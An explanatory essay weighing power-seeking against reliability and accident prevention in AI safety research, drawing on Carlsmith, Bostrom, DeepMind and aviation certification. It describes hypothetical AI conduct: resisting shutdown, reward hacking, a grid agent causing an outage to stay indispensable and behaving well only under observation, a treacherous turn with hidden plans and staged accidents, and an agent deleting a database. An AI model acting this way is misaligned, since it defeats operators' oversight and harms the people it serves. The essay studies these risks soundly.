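# Does centring AI safety on power-seeking neglect reliability and accident prevention?

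## Power-seeking, accidents and reliability: the basic distinctions

AI safety is the field of research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about which harms deserve most of the effort. One influential school organises its work around the danger that a capable AI system will take or keep control against human wishes because control helps it reach its goals. Critics object that this neglects more ordinary failures, in which a system makes a mistake, causes damage while completing a task, or handles a request correctly one day and fails at the same request the next. They say that researchers who put power-seeking first dismiss work on these failures as product engineering that companies will do anyway, or as research that merely makes AI more capable. Much of the disagreement depends on a few terms that the two sides use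 differently.

### Why power is useful to almost any agent

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that pursues goals by planning and acting. The classic example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a machine built to play chess would cause trouble unless its designers took great care.

A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play without electricity. It also has a reason to acquire more hardware, which would improve its play, and to resist being given a different goal, which would lead it to play less chess. These reasons follow from the goal plus some ability to foresee consequences, and don't require malice or an evolved survival instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each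 step to a single conditional sentence and admitted exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. He concluded that someone has to design the goals of autonomous systems properly, not that people should stop building them.

Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and it is convergent if it helps, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase from 2012, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates are staying in operation, gathering resources, gaining information and keeping options open. Tarsney (2025) recounts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the word "power" played little part in the original papers by Omohundro and Bostrom. Later writers used it to cover the whole list, since everything on it increases an agent's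 ability to get what it is after. Power-seeking is an AI system gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help it reach its goals. An agent can therefore have power without seeking it, for example if an administrator carelessly sets permissions that give it sweeping access to a company's files.

Whether real systems will behave this way is a separate question, and philosophers have disputed the inference that agents will pursue power because it would help them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often combined: that power would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it does not follow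 that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Tarsney is more sympathetic. Using an abstract model of decision-making, he concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he also proves that an observer often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. This limits what the idea can predict, though less so for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A person can therefore find the term "power-seeking" useful without accepting the forecast that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

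Power-seeking came to be seen as the main danger from AI in good part because *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave the worry a standard form. Its argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build highly capable systems that plan and understand their strategic situation; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but are still attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, with very large effects; (5) the problem grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He made clear that this was one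 of a broader set of worries grouped under "AI alignment", the project of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he chose it because he considered it "the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior".

Introductory material has narrowed too. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, published an article on existential risk from AI that named power-seeking as the main concern but not the only one. In 2025 it replaced that article with one specifically about power-seeking, as Zershaaneh of 80,000 Hours explained in a forum post. The current version, *Loss of control*, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, and the organisation covers other AI risks elsewhere. The profile's examples of developers failing to shape what their systems do include an AI agent that reportedly deleted a firm's entire production database.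 Nobody suggests that the agent was seeking power, and the episode looks like an accident, but the profile uses it to support a case about power-seeking.

### The accident agenda of 2016

Accidents had their own research agenda well before that. In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of practical problems for machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or from trial and error. Dario Amodei, the lead author, described the motive in an interview, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*. He had worked on speech recognisers that performed very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but terribly on accented or noisy speech, and he disliked the idea of deploying systems that fail unpredictably. He had also read warnings about machines smarter than humans from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He found these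 thought-provoking but too far from anything a machine-learning researcher could test, and he wanted something in between.

The result, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of AI systems. It sorts them by where the design went wrong. Designers may choose the wrong objective function, the measure that scores how well the system is doing. They may have the right measure but find it too expensive to consult often. Or the measure may be fine and the trouble comes from the learning, because the system acts on too little experience or on experience of the wrong kind. Five research problems fall out of this, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

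- Avoiding negative side effects means keeping the robot from knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking means keeping it from gaming its score, for instance by disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight means getting it to throw out stray candy wrappers and set aside stray phones when it cannot ask the owner about every object.
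- Safe exploration means letting it experiment with mopping strategies without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift means that it copes when its surroundings differ from those of its training, since habits that suit an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not want. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or scrape walls, and nobody can list every such hazard in advance. If the objective covers only one part of the environment, the system gives no value to the rest and will accept a large disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for general remedies. One was to penalise an agent's influence over its environment, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of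 water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. They saw that the obvious measure of influence fails because it counts how precisely an agent can control its future, so a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses scores only one bit. The measure needed more work, but people worried about power-seeking share the aim of building an agent that limits its own influence.

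The 2016 definition of an accident is also wider than the everyday one. It covers harm from a badly specified objective in a superintelligent agent, which the paper mentions as an extreme scenario that researchers need not invoke to make progress. An AI takeover would therefore count as an accident, since no human designer intended it. The dispute over neglect needs a narrower definition, in which an accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone, including the system, trying to cause it. This covers the broken vase but not an agent that locks out its operators to stay in control. People talk past each other when they don't separate the two definitions, because it can be true both that accident research has always included runaway agents and that research on runaway agents leaves accidents out.

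Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented its five problems as more than routine maintenance, calling them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

### Reliability and robustness

An accident is an event, whereas reliability is a property of a system. It describes how consistently, robustly and predictably the system performs, rather than how often it succeeds on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where good average performance is not enough, and breaks it into dimensions measured separately from accuracy.

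Average success rates can hide differences in reliability. Two agents might each complete half of their tasks, but the first always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task in every run. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs, and then average over tasks. The first agent scores a perfect 1 because its *p* is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0 because its *p* is always one half. Both would get the same score on a conventional benchmark, but a user could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes and could not tell which tasks to give the second.

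Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or circumstances differ from those of training or testing. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing accuracy under disturbance by accuracy under normal conditions. The disturbances can be mundane, such as a tool that times out, a date in a different format, or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% after such rewording scores 0.75. Safety researchers have long treated robustness as a separate category. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes it as "withstanding hazards" and lists it alongside monitoring, alignment and what it calls systemic safety.

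Reliability and freedom from accidents overlap but are not the same. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase on every run is consistent but still causes accidents, while an erratic agent whose worst failure is a badly formatted table may never hurt anyone.

### One burnt-out line, three causes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), connects these terms through an example of an AI agent running a power grid. The agent is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance and sends too much current through it. The line burns out and the power fails. The line also burns out in two variations of the example.

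In the original version, the agent does not know that its action will cause an outage, either because the overdue maintenance was missing from its records or because it failed to see what the records implied. The outage is both a side effect and an accident. It also fits what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, which is harm from a short sequence of outputs that the system did not know would be harmful. The remedies come from ordinary safety engineering: better information, a more capable agent, a separate check that blocks any load above the line's safe limit, and a gradual rollout that starts where failures would do little harm.

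Now suppose the agent is reckless. It received a warning about the line but overrode it because rerouting the current would have meant missing its delivery target. The outage is still an accident in the narrow sense, since it was a side effect that nobody was trying to cause. But better records would not have helped, because the agent already had the relevant fact. A hard limit on the load would help, as would requiring human approval for any override or training the agent to give warnings more weight than targets. This version is awkward to classify. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they count information present in the system as knowledge even if the system cannot put it into words. The reckless agent may well be misaligned by that definition, although its only aim was to finish its job.

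Finally, suppose that the agent seeks power. It burns out the line because operators struggling with an outage will depend on it and hesitate to shut it down. The outage is now part of the agent's plan rather than a side effect. More complete maintenance records would only help it choose the best line to burn. Testing also becomes less informative, because the agent has a reason to behave well while people are watching. For such systems, Shah and colleagues propose combining training meant to prevent such goals from forming with measures from computer security, such as treating the AI as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

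A repair crew would find the same charred cable in each case. To choose a remedy, investigators would have to find out what information the agent had and what, if anything, it gained from the outage.

### What the charge of neglect contains

The complaint that a focus on power-seeking neglects reliability combines three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the agendas in question leave out reliability, which a reader can check by looking at what their proponents fund, publish and rule out. The second is that the focus on power-seeking causes this omission. That could be false even if reliability is missing, for example if safety researchers leave the subject alone because companies already have commercial reasons to pursue it. The third is that the omission is a mistake, which it may not be if others do that work well enough.

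The DeepMind paper distinguishes four areas of risk and sets one of them, mistakes, out of scope. The omission is partial, because the paper includes "robust training" among its measures against misalignment. The reasons it gives are that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, and that many people are already working to make AI more capable. A prior interest in power-seeking may have influenced these judgements, but the text does not show that it did. Whether the omission was an error is a separate question, which depends on whether the judgements are right.

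There are three competing answers to this question. The first is that safety research should concentrate on power-seeking systems, which might work against human control, because ordinary engineering can contain failures in systems that do not resist it. The second is that reliability is a safety problem in its own right, because undependable systems can do grave harm without any hostile aim, and neither rising capability nor work on power-seeking will make them reliable on its own. The third is that reliability research mainly leads companies to deploy AI sooner and does little to make it safer once deployed.

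## The case for putting power-seeking first

Researchers who put power-seeking first argue that it is harder to correct than a breakdown. People can usually stop a machine that has broken down, find the fault and repair it, but a capable agent that is trying to stay in control will resist each of those steps. These researchers can still accept that unreliable AI does damage, and even that it currently does more damage than power-seeking.

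### Passive damage and active opposition

Near the start of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with plane crashes and reactor meltdowns, which can be disastrous but do only passive damage. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". An agent with a use for power would try to avoid being stopped, perhaps with more intelligence than the people trying to stop it. A system that doesn't seek power can do only the harm that its existing powers allow, and it won't try to keep those powers when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it "much harder to see why humans would fail to notice, contain, and correct" such a problem before it endangered humanity's whole future.

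Carlsmith's six premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make plans using a model of the world that is good enough to show how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead but doesn't qualify, because it has no model of anything beyond the board. In 2021 Carlsmith gave about a 65% chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable before 2070. His fourth premise also requires the unintended power-seeking to do roughly a trillion dollars of damage in total.

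Carlsmith narrows AI failures in general down to power-seeking in two steps. He first separates bad objectives from poor performance. If an AI built to make money on the stock market buys a share that then falls, its designer didn't want that result, but the objective was right, so Carlsmith treats the loss as a failure of competence. He keeps the word "misaligned" for behaviour that goes wrong because of the system's objectives, whether or not the system knows it is doing harm. He compares the incompetent system to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and the misaligned one to an employee who steals from the company.

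Carlsmith then separates bad objectives in general from those that lead to power-seeking. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but he sees no threat to the entire future, because the system isn't hacking into other computers to improve its plans or resisting attempts to remove it from the grid.

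The argument still needs a reason to expect that advanced systems with bad objectives will usually seek power. Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, which he illustrates with an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith accepts that training might produce a system that has bad objectives but never considers seizing power. He suspects this is hard to arrange, because such a system would have to keep passing over useful options it can see.

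Thorstad objects that showing AI objectives are hard to get right does not show that they will go wrong in a way that leads an agent to disempower humanity. In its usual sense, "misaligned" covers any goal that people would not want an AI to have, and many such goals would never lead to disempowerment. The agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or want something else so much that the gain outweighed the harm. Carlsmith's estimate is compatible with this objection, since the risk could be 5%, or even twice that, even if most bad objectives would not lead to disempowerment. A risk of that size to everyone's future could still deserve priority over many smaller harms that are certain to happen.

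Carlsmith does not recommend in the report how to divide up research. He writes that other kinds of failure are also worth addressing, and he leaves aside what anyone can do about power-seeking and how that work compares with work on other problems. His argument supports putting power-seeking first only if people would handle the other failures well enough.

### Trying to help and succeeding at it

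Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, drew a similar line between objectives and performance in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In his example, a human assistant who is doing their best may still buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, or fail to foresee a task's bad side effect. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned, because alignment concerns motives. Christiano considered wider definitions defensible, but he preferred his own because the additional problems they cover seemed to him "much less urgent" and likely to need totally different techniques.

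Christiano does not argue for that ranking in the essay, and one of his examples counts against it. He notes that an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. That would be a failure of competence, and it could lead to the kind of takeover that makes alignment urgent. Distinguishing motives from abilities is useful for dividing up research, since they call for different methods, but it doesn't follow that all work on abilities can wait.

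*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) gives a reason for putting power-seeking first. A system that did well in training may break in an unfamiliar situation, or it may stay competent while pursuing an objective that differs from the one its trainers had in mind in a way that never showed in training. A single robustness score would count both as failures. Mikulik considers the competent failure more dangerous in general, since an agent that keeps its abilities could use them to hinder a shutdown. He therefore proposes thinking of robustness along two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. More robustness is not always better on this view, because people may prefer a system with the wrong objective to become totally confused in new surroundings.

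Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes, and commenters on the post disagreed about how to tell the failures apart. An image classifier that mislabels a doctored picture of a panda may lack an ability, or it may have learned a goal slightly different from accurate classification. One commenter's clearer example was robots that have the right reward function but do badly in new settings because their search cannot find a good plan.

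A commenter in the discussion also wrote that capability failures seem much more benign than alignment failures, and that we might expect them to "go away with scale" while alignment failures get worse. If true, this would be the strongest reason for safety researchers to leave incompetence to the companies that build ever larger models. The early evidence is mixed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that in several settings larger models had higher error incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run, but a larger share does not necessarily mean more errors.

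### Google DeepMind's reasons for setting mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues explain why an AI company might leave incompetence out of its safety agenda. They group risks by cause, so that the risks in each group share remedies.

| Area | What drives the risk | Place in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user who wants to cause harm | In scope |
| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | In scope |
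| Mistakes | A complex world that the AI system misjudges | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems | Out of scope |

The agenda deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold to society, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. A self-driving car crash does not qualify, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. For lesser risks, they mostly favour releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. They reject that approach for severe harm because waiting for the first incident would be too late. The threshold therefore excludes most everyday unreliability from the agenda, even before the argument about mistakes is considered.

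That argument starts from the premise that AI mistakes involve no adversary. An engineer testing a bridge needn't worry that it will hide its faults during the inspection. When nothing is working against the engineers, testing and other standard practices can reduce risk drastically, and Shah and colleagues expect these practices to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They point out that human mistakes are already extremely unlikely to cause severe harm, though they admit this is partly because they set a high threshold for what counts as severe. Where attackers are a concern, existing defences are designed to withstand deliberate sabotage, so they should also withstand mistakes.

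They propose four remedies. The first, which many people are already working on, is to make AI more capable, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. Where people need more assurance, they can also:

- keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, as the leaders of the United States and China did when they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons;
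- use a shield, a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect, as engineers did for an AI that cools data centres;
- deploy in stages, raising the stakes only as they find and fix problems, as the makers of self-driving cars have done.

More capability won't always help. Shah and colleagues mention that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only the digital records may decide badly. A more capable system with the same records would still lack that information. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) also points out that people who want to avoid an AI takeover may object to work on, say, false statements by chatbots because it makes AI more competent. Mikulik's argument supports this objection, since greater competence is only good in a system with the right objective. Greater capability, the first remedy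 for mistakes that DeepMind lists, could therefore make its main worry worse.

Shah and colleagues name two settings in which severe harm from mistakes is more plausible. The first is scientific research, where an AI might invent something without realising it is dangerous. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. An AI might have developed it if scientists had not already warned of the risks. The second is the military, where competition could push armed forces to deploy AI even though the stakes are extreme.

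### How a good accident record can mislead

In a story from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), success in preventing accidents leaves people less prepared for a worse danger. AI systems drive trucks and fly military drones, and occasionally a truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, and some people call for smarter systems with more common sense. The smarter systems have fewer accidents, so the public concludes that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." A research group then builds a far more general AI and tests it in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so the researchers release it. But the AI was cooperating only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

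The AI need not plan the betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Eventually it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it. He also suggests that an AI might stage an accident as part of its strategy, malfunctioning in some reassuring way so that engineers learn the wrong lesson from the post-mortem and trust its successor too much.

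A haulage firm can learn a good deal about its trucks from a long run of safe journeys. But those journeys are very weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with a chance to take control, because a trustworthy agent and a patient deceiver would both behave well in tests. This is no objection to reliability research that lowers the accident rate, since the trucks in the story do become safer. The mistake is to treat the falling rate as proof that AI is safe in general. Bostrom also assumes that accidents decline as AI gets smarter. If they don't, people will have less reason to relax.

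### The argument from urgency

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the next year alone carried "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, within a year on the current course. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was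 alarmed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

Carlsmith's revised 2022 estimate of more than 10% covered the whole period to 2070. If Christiano is even roughly right, researchers have little time, and it makes sense to spend most of it on the failure that allows no second attempt. Christiano's figures are one person's judgement about something that has never happened, and others will give lower ones. Even a risk a tenth as large would justify a great deal of work.

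Short timelines also weaken the assumption that people will catch other failures. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. A company that cannot spot the early signs of a takeover may also miss a serious accident. His most immediate demand, that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, would give people more time to work on either problem.

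Christiano also told the Toronto audience that most of them would most likely die "because of an AI accident". He meant a takeover that no person intended, which counts as an accident in the broad sense that Amodei and colleagues used in 2016. A listener who took "accident" in its everyday sense would have heard an argument for accident prevention.

### What the argument takes for granted

The claim that people can contain ordinary failures holds only if they notice errors while they can still undo them, errors in different places do not all occur at once, and companies use the safety methods that already exist.

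Noticing errors is harder than the DeepMind agenda might suggest, because its main tools are designed to detect other problems. One tool, informed oversight, aims to let people know everything the AI knew when it produced an output, so that they can judge whether they endorse its reasons. If an overseer asked about a plan's side effects, the AI would either report them or decide to hide them, and a decision to hide them would appear in its internal processing. This fails if the AI never foresaw the side effects. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not predict, and they acknowledge that such cases need different approaches. Monitoring has a similar limit. A monitor that uses little compute passes the most suspicious or unclear outputs to a more capable one, but an honest error may not seem suspicious or unclear.

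Defences against attackers will stop only some blunders. A locked control room keeps out both a saboteur and a lost visitor, but it doesn't stop an operator with a key from turning the wrong valve. An AI agent at work is usually in the operator's position, because it has already been given access to the systems it could damage by mistake.

Recovery is also in doubt. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, although they lack the AI's intelligence. They copy themselves, and they can be very hard to contain even though they don't plan. An AI that created a dangerous organism by mistake could therefore start a disaster that people fail to correct, without ever seeking power. Mirror life is the same kind of case. DeepMind treats it as an exception, but it undermines the general claim that harm stays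 manageable as long as nobody is fighting back. It will also matter more as AI takes on more scientific research.

Past human error may also be a poor guide to AI error, because people mostly make mistakes separately, whereas copies of one model may share a flaw and fail together.

The last condition is that companies do the safety engineering. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be under control "as long as we continue to apply these" precautions to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees that testing, staged deployment and several layers of defence should significantly reduce accidents when developers implement them properly. It adds that AI development often follows the "move fast and break things" habit of consumer software, where a failure is usually just an inconvenience, rather than the norms of aviation or nuclear engineering. Shah and colleagues warn that competition could cause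 a race to the bottom on safety, which is also why they worry about military use. Staged deployment also depends on people having time to notice and react to problems, and Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will accelerate its own development until very little of that time is left.

Even with these weaknesses, mistakes are less dangerous than a takeover. But the weaknesses mean that DeepMind's low estimate of the danger from mistakes assumes somebody does the safety work, and companies in a race may have reasons to skip it.

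### Long chains of unknowing errors

DeepMind's definition of a mistake covers only short sequences of outputs. Suppose an AI agent schedules inspections for an electricity company. The company changes the meaning of a date field in its records without telling the agent, so the agent postpones inspections of the oldest lines for a year. Several of those lines then fail in the same cold week, leading to a blackout. No single decision caused the blackout, and the agent never had the information to notice the problem.

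The blackout isn't misalignment, because the agent did not know that it was causing harm. It isn't a mistake either, because the chain of events is too long. To separate mistakes from structural risks, Shah and colleagues require a mistake to be short enough for the surrounding social and technical conditions to stay roughly constant. Whether the blackout is a structural risk depends on which of their descriptions one uses. It fits the one in the body of the paper, where structural risks are harms that nobody intends and whose causes extend over so long that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them. The summary instead describes harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that changing one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The blackout doesn't fit this description, since one extra check on one agent would have prevented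 it.

Either way, the case falls outside the agenda. Shah and colleagues allow for this, since they say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. But their reassurance that standard safety engineering will catch mistakes does not automatically apply here. Having a year to correct the schedule helps only if someone looks at it. A fast agent can also take thousands of steps in an afternoon, leaving people almost no time to intervene. An agent that disregards a warning it has received is a different hard case, because it has the relevant knowledge and still isn't seeking power.

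### What the agenda keeps

DeepMind's plan for misalignment includes robust training, which exposes a system to a wider range of situations. Developers can select the examples from which the system would learn most, automatically generate inputs that make it fail, and keep training it after release. The plan also calls for better estimates of the model's uncertainty, which help developers choose what training data to add and help determine when a monitor should bring in a stronger check.

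Some of the proposed design rules would also suit the office-cleaning robot of 2016. An AI could tell users what it is doing, check with them before any important and irreversible action, and pause if their feedback is unexpectedly negative. Shah and colleagues also rely on robust training to address mistakes, and want developers to make systems highly robust before deploying them in stages. Research that improves these methods therefore helps with both power-seeking and accidents.

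Researchers' reasons for doing the work still affect which failures they look for. A researcher worried about hidden objectives will search for the rare situation in which a system turns against its overseers, while one worried about reliability will give the system the same harmless request fifty times and count the failures.

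## The case for reliability as a safety problem in its own right

Google DeepMind's researchers leave AI mistakes to standard safety engineering and expect people to apply it. Those who see reliability as a safety problem in its own right reply that, for AI, much of that engineering doesn't exist yet. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry built their safety engineering over decades, with dedicated research, detailed standards and regulators who could keep a dangerous machine out of service. They argue that AI needs the same, and that better models and research on power-seeking won't produce it as a by-product.

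### How regulators judge an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), grades each way an aircraft's systems could fail by how bad the result would be, and failures with worse results must be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
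| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the risk. One in a billion flight hours is the limit for a single type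 of failure, and the total for the whole aircraft can be higher.

To pass, aircraft designers must assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. They add backups, keep systems apart so that one failure doesn't cause another, warn the crew, and design parts to fail in ways that limit the damage. The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If contaminated fuel causes every failure and always stops both pumps, they will fail together once in 100,000 hours, so the second pump adds no protection.

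No manufacturer could demonstrate such low rates by testing alone, since a billion hours is more than 110,000 years of continuous flight. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the safety of critical computer systems, therefore argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that very high confidence also requires thoroughly understanding how the critical parts work inside.

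Rabanser and colleagues survey similar practices in other dangerous industries. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probabilities, likely radiation doses and economic costs. Chemical plants study how a small deviation in a process could spread and grow. Many safety systems can switch to a safe mode with fewer functions when conditions become too uncertain. Engineers also investigate near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from the refining and chemicals industry, lists near-miss investigations among the core tasks of reliability engineering, which manufacturers have relied on since the aftermath of the Second World War.

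These methods still depend on people thinking of the right hazards. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the failures behind modern aircraft accidents came when engineers decided what a system had to guard against, and none came later, from failing to check that the system met its specification. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control program called MCAS acted on data from a faulty sensor, and its designers had not dealt with the possibility of a single sensor failing.

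### What an average success rate leaves out

Developers usually judge an AI agent by the share of test tasks it completes. Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the leading critics of this practice. They and their colleagues describe two imaginary agents that manage files, both successful on 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or puts a document in the wrong place. When the second failed, it permanently deleted shared documents and overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would score the two equally, even though the second agent's mistakes do much more harm.

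*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, says it is common for most of an AI agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. It recommends testing whether people can recover from an agent's errors and measuring everything the agent does during a task, since an agent can reach the right result in a dangerous way.

Even a safety score can obscure rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, and subtract the result from one. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of them. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure the worst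 cases, but multiplying probability by severity can obscure them too. Aviation avoids this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity.

The Princeton group wants organisations to set minimum standards of consistency and safety before an agent moves from trials to real work, with higher standards for more independent agents. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise fails unpredictably can be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but would be unacceptable if nobody checked. The group also wants companies to report incidents and study their causes. It thinks better models won't solve the problem on their own, partly because agents' reliability improved far less than their accuracy in its tests.

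Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, made a similar case at a meeting in July 2026. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports his complaint that the field has benchmarks for how well a model writes code but none for how often it will delete a company's live database. Serious failures are rare, so even a year of testing may reveal little about them. Gleave wants a technical standard that would give people more than 99% confidence that a system meeting it is safe. Aviation demands far more than that, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write such a standard.

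### Two crashes and a cancer adviser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 accident agenda against real failures. They took three of its problems, found cases that seemed to fit, and looked at what investigators had concluded about them.

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was supposed to step in but had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. AI safety researchers call this problem absent supervision and would advise a company to plan for it. Uber had planned for it by giving managers the ability to review how operators behaved and warn them, but according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, "they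 rarely did so". The board faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Two years earlier, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into a truck because the system didn't distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. It neither braked nor warned the driver, who died. Researchers who worry about power-seeking put much effort into designing agents that people can interrupt, but this driver could have overridden the car at any moment and did not. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, and found that Autopilot did not check well enough that drivers were paying attention when it monitored how they handled the steering wheel.

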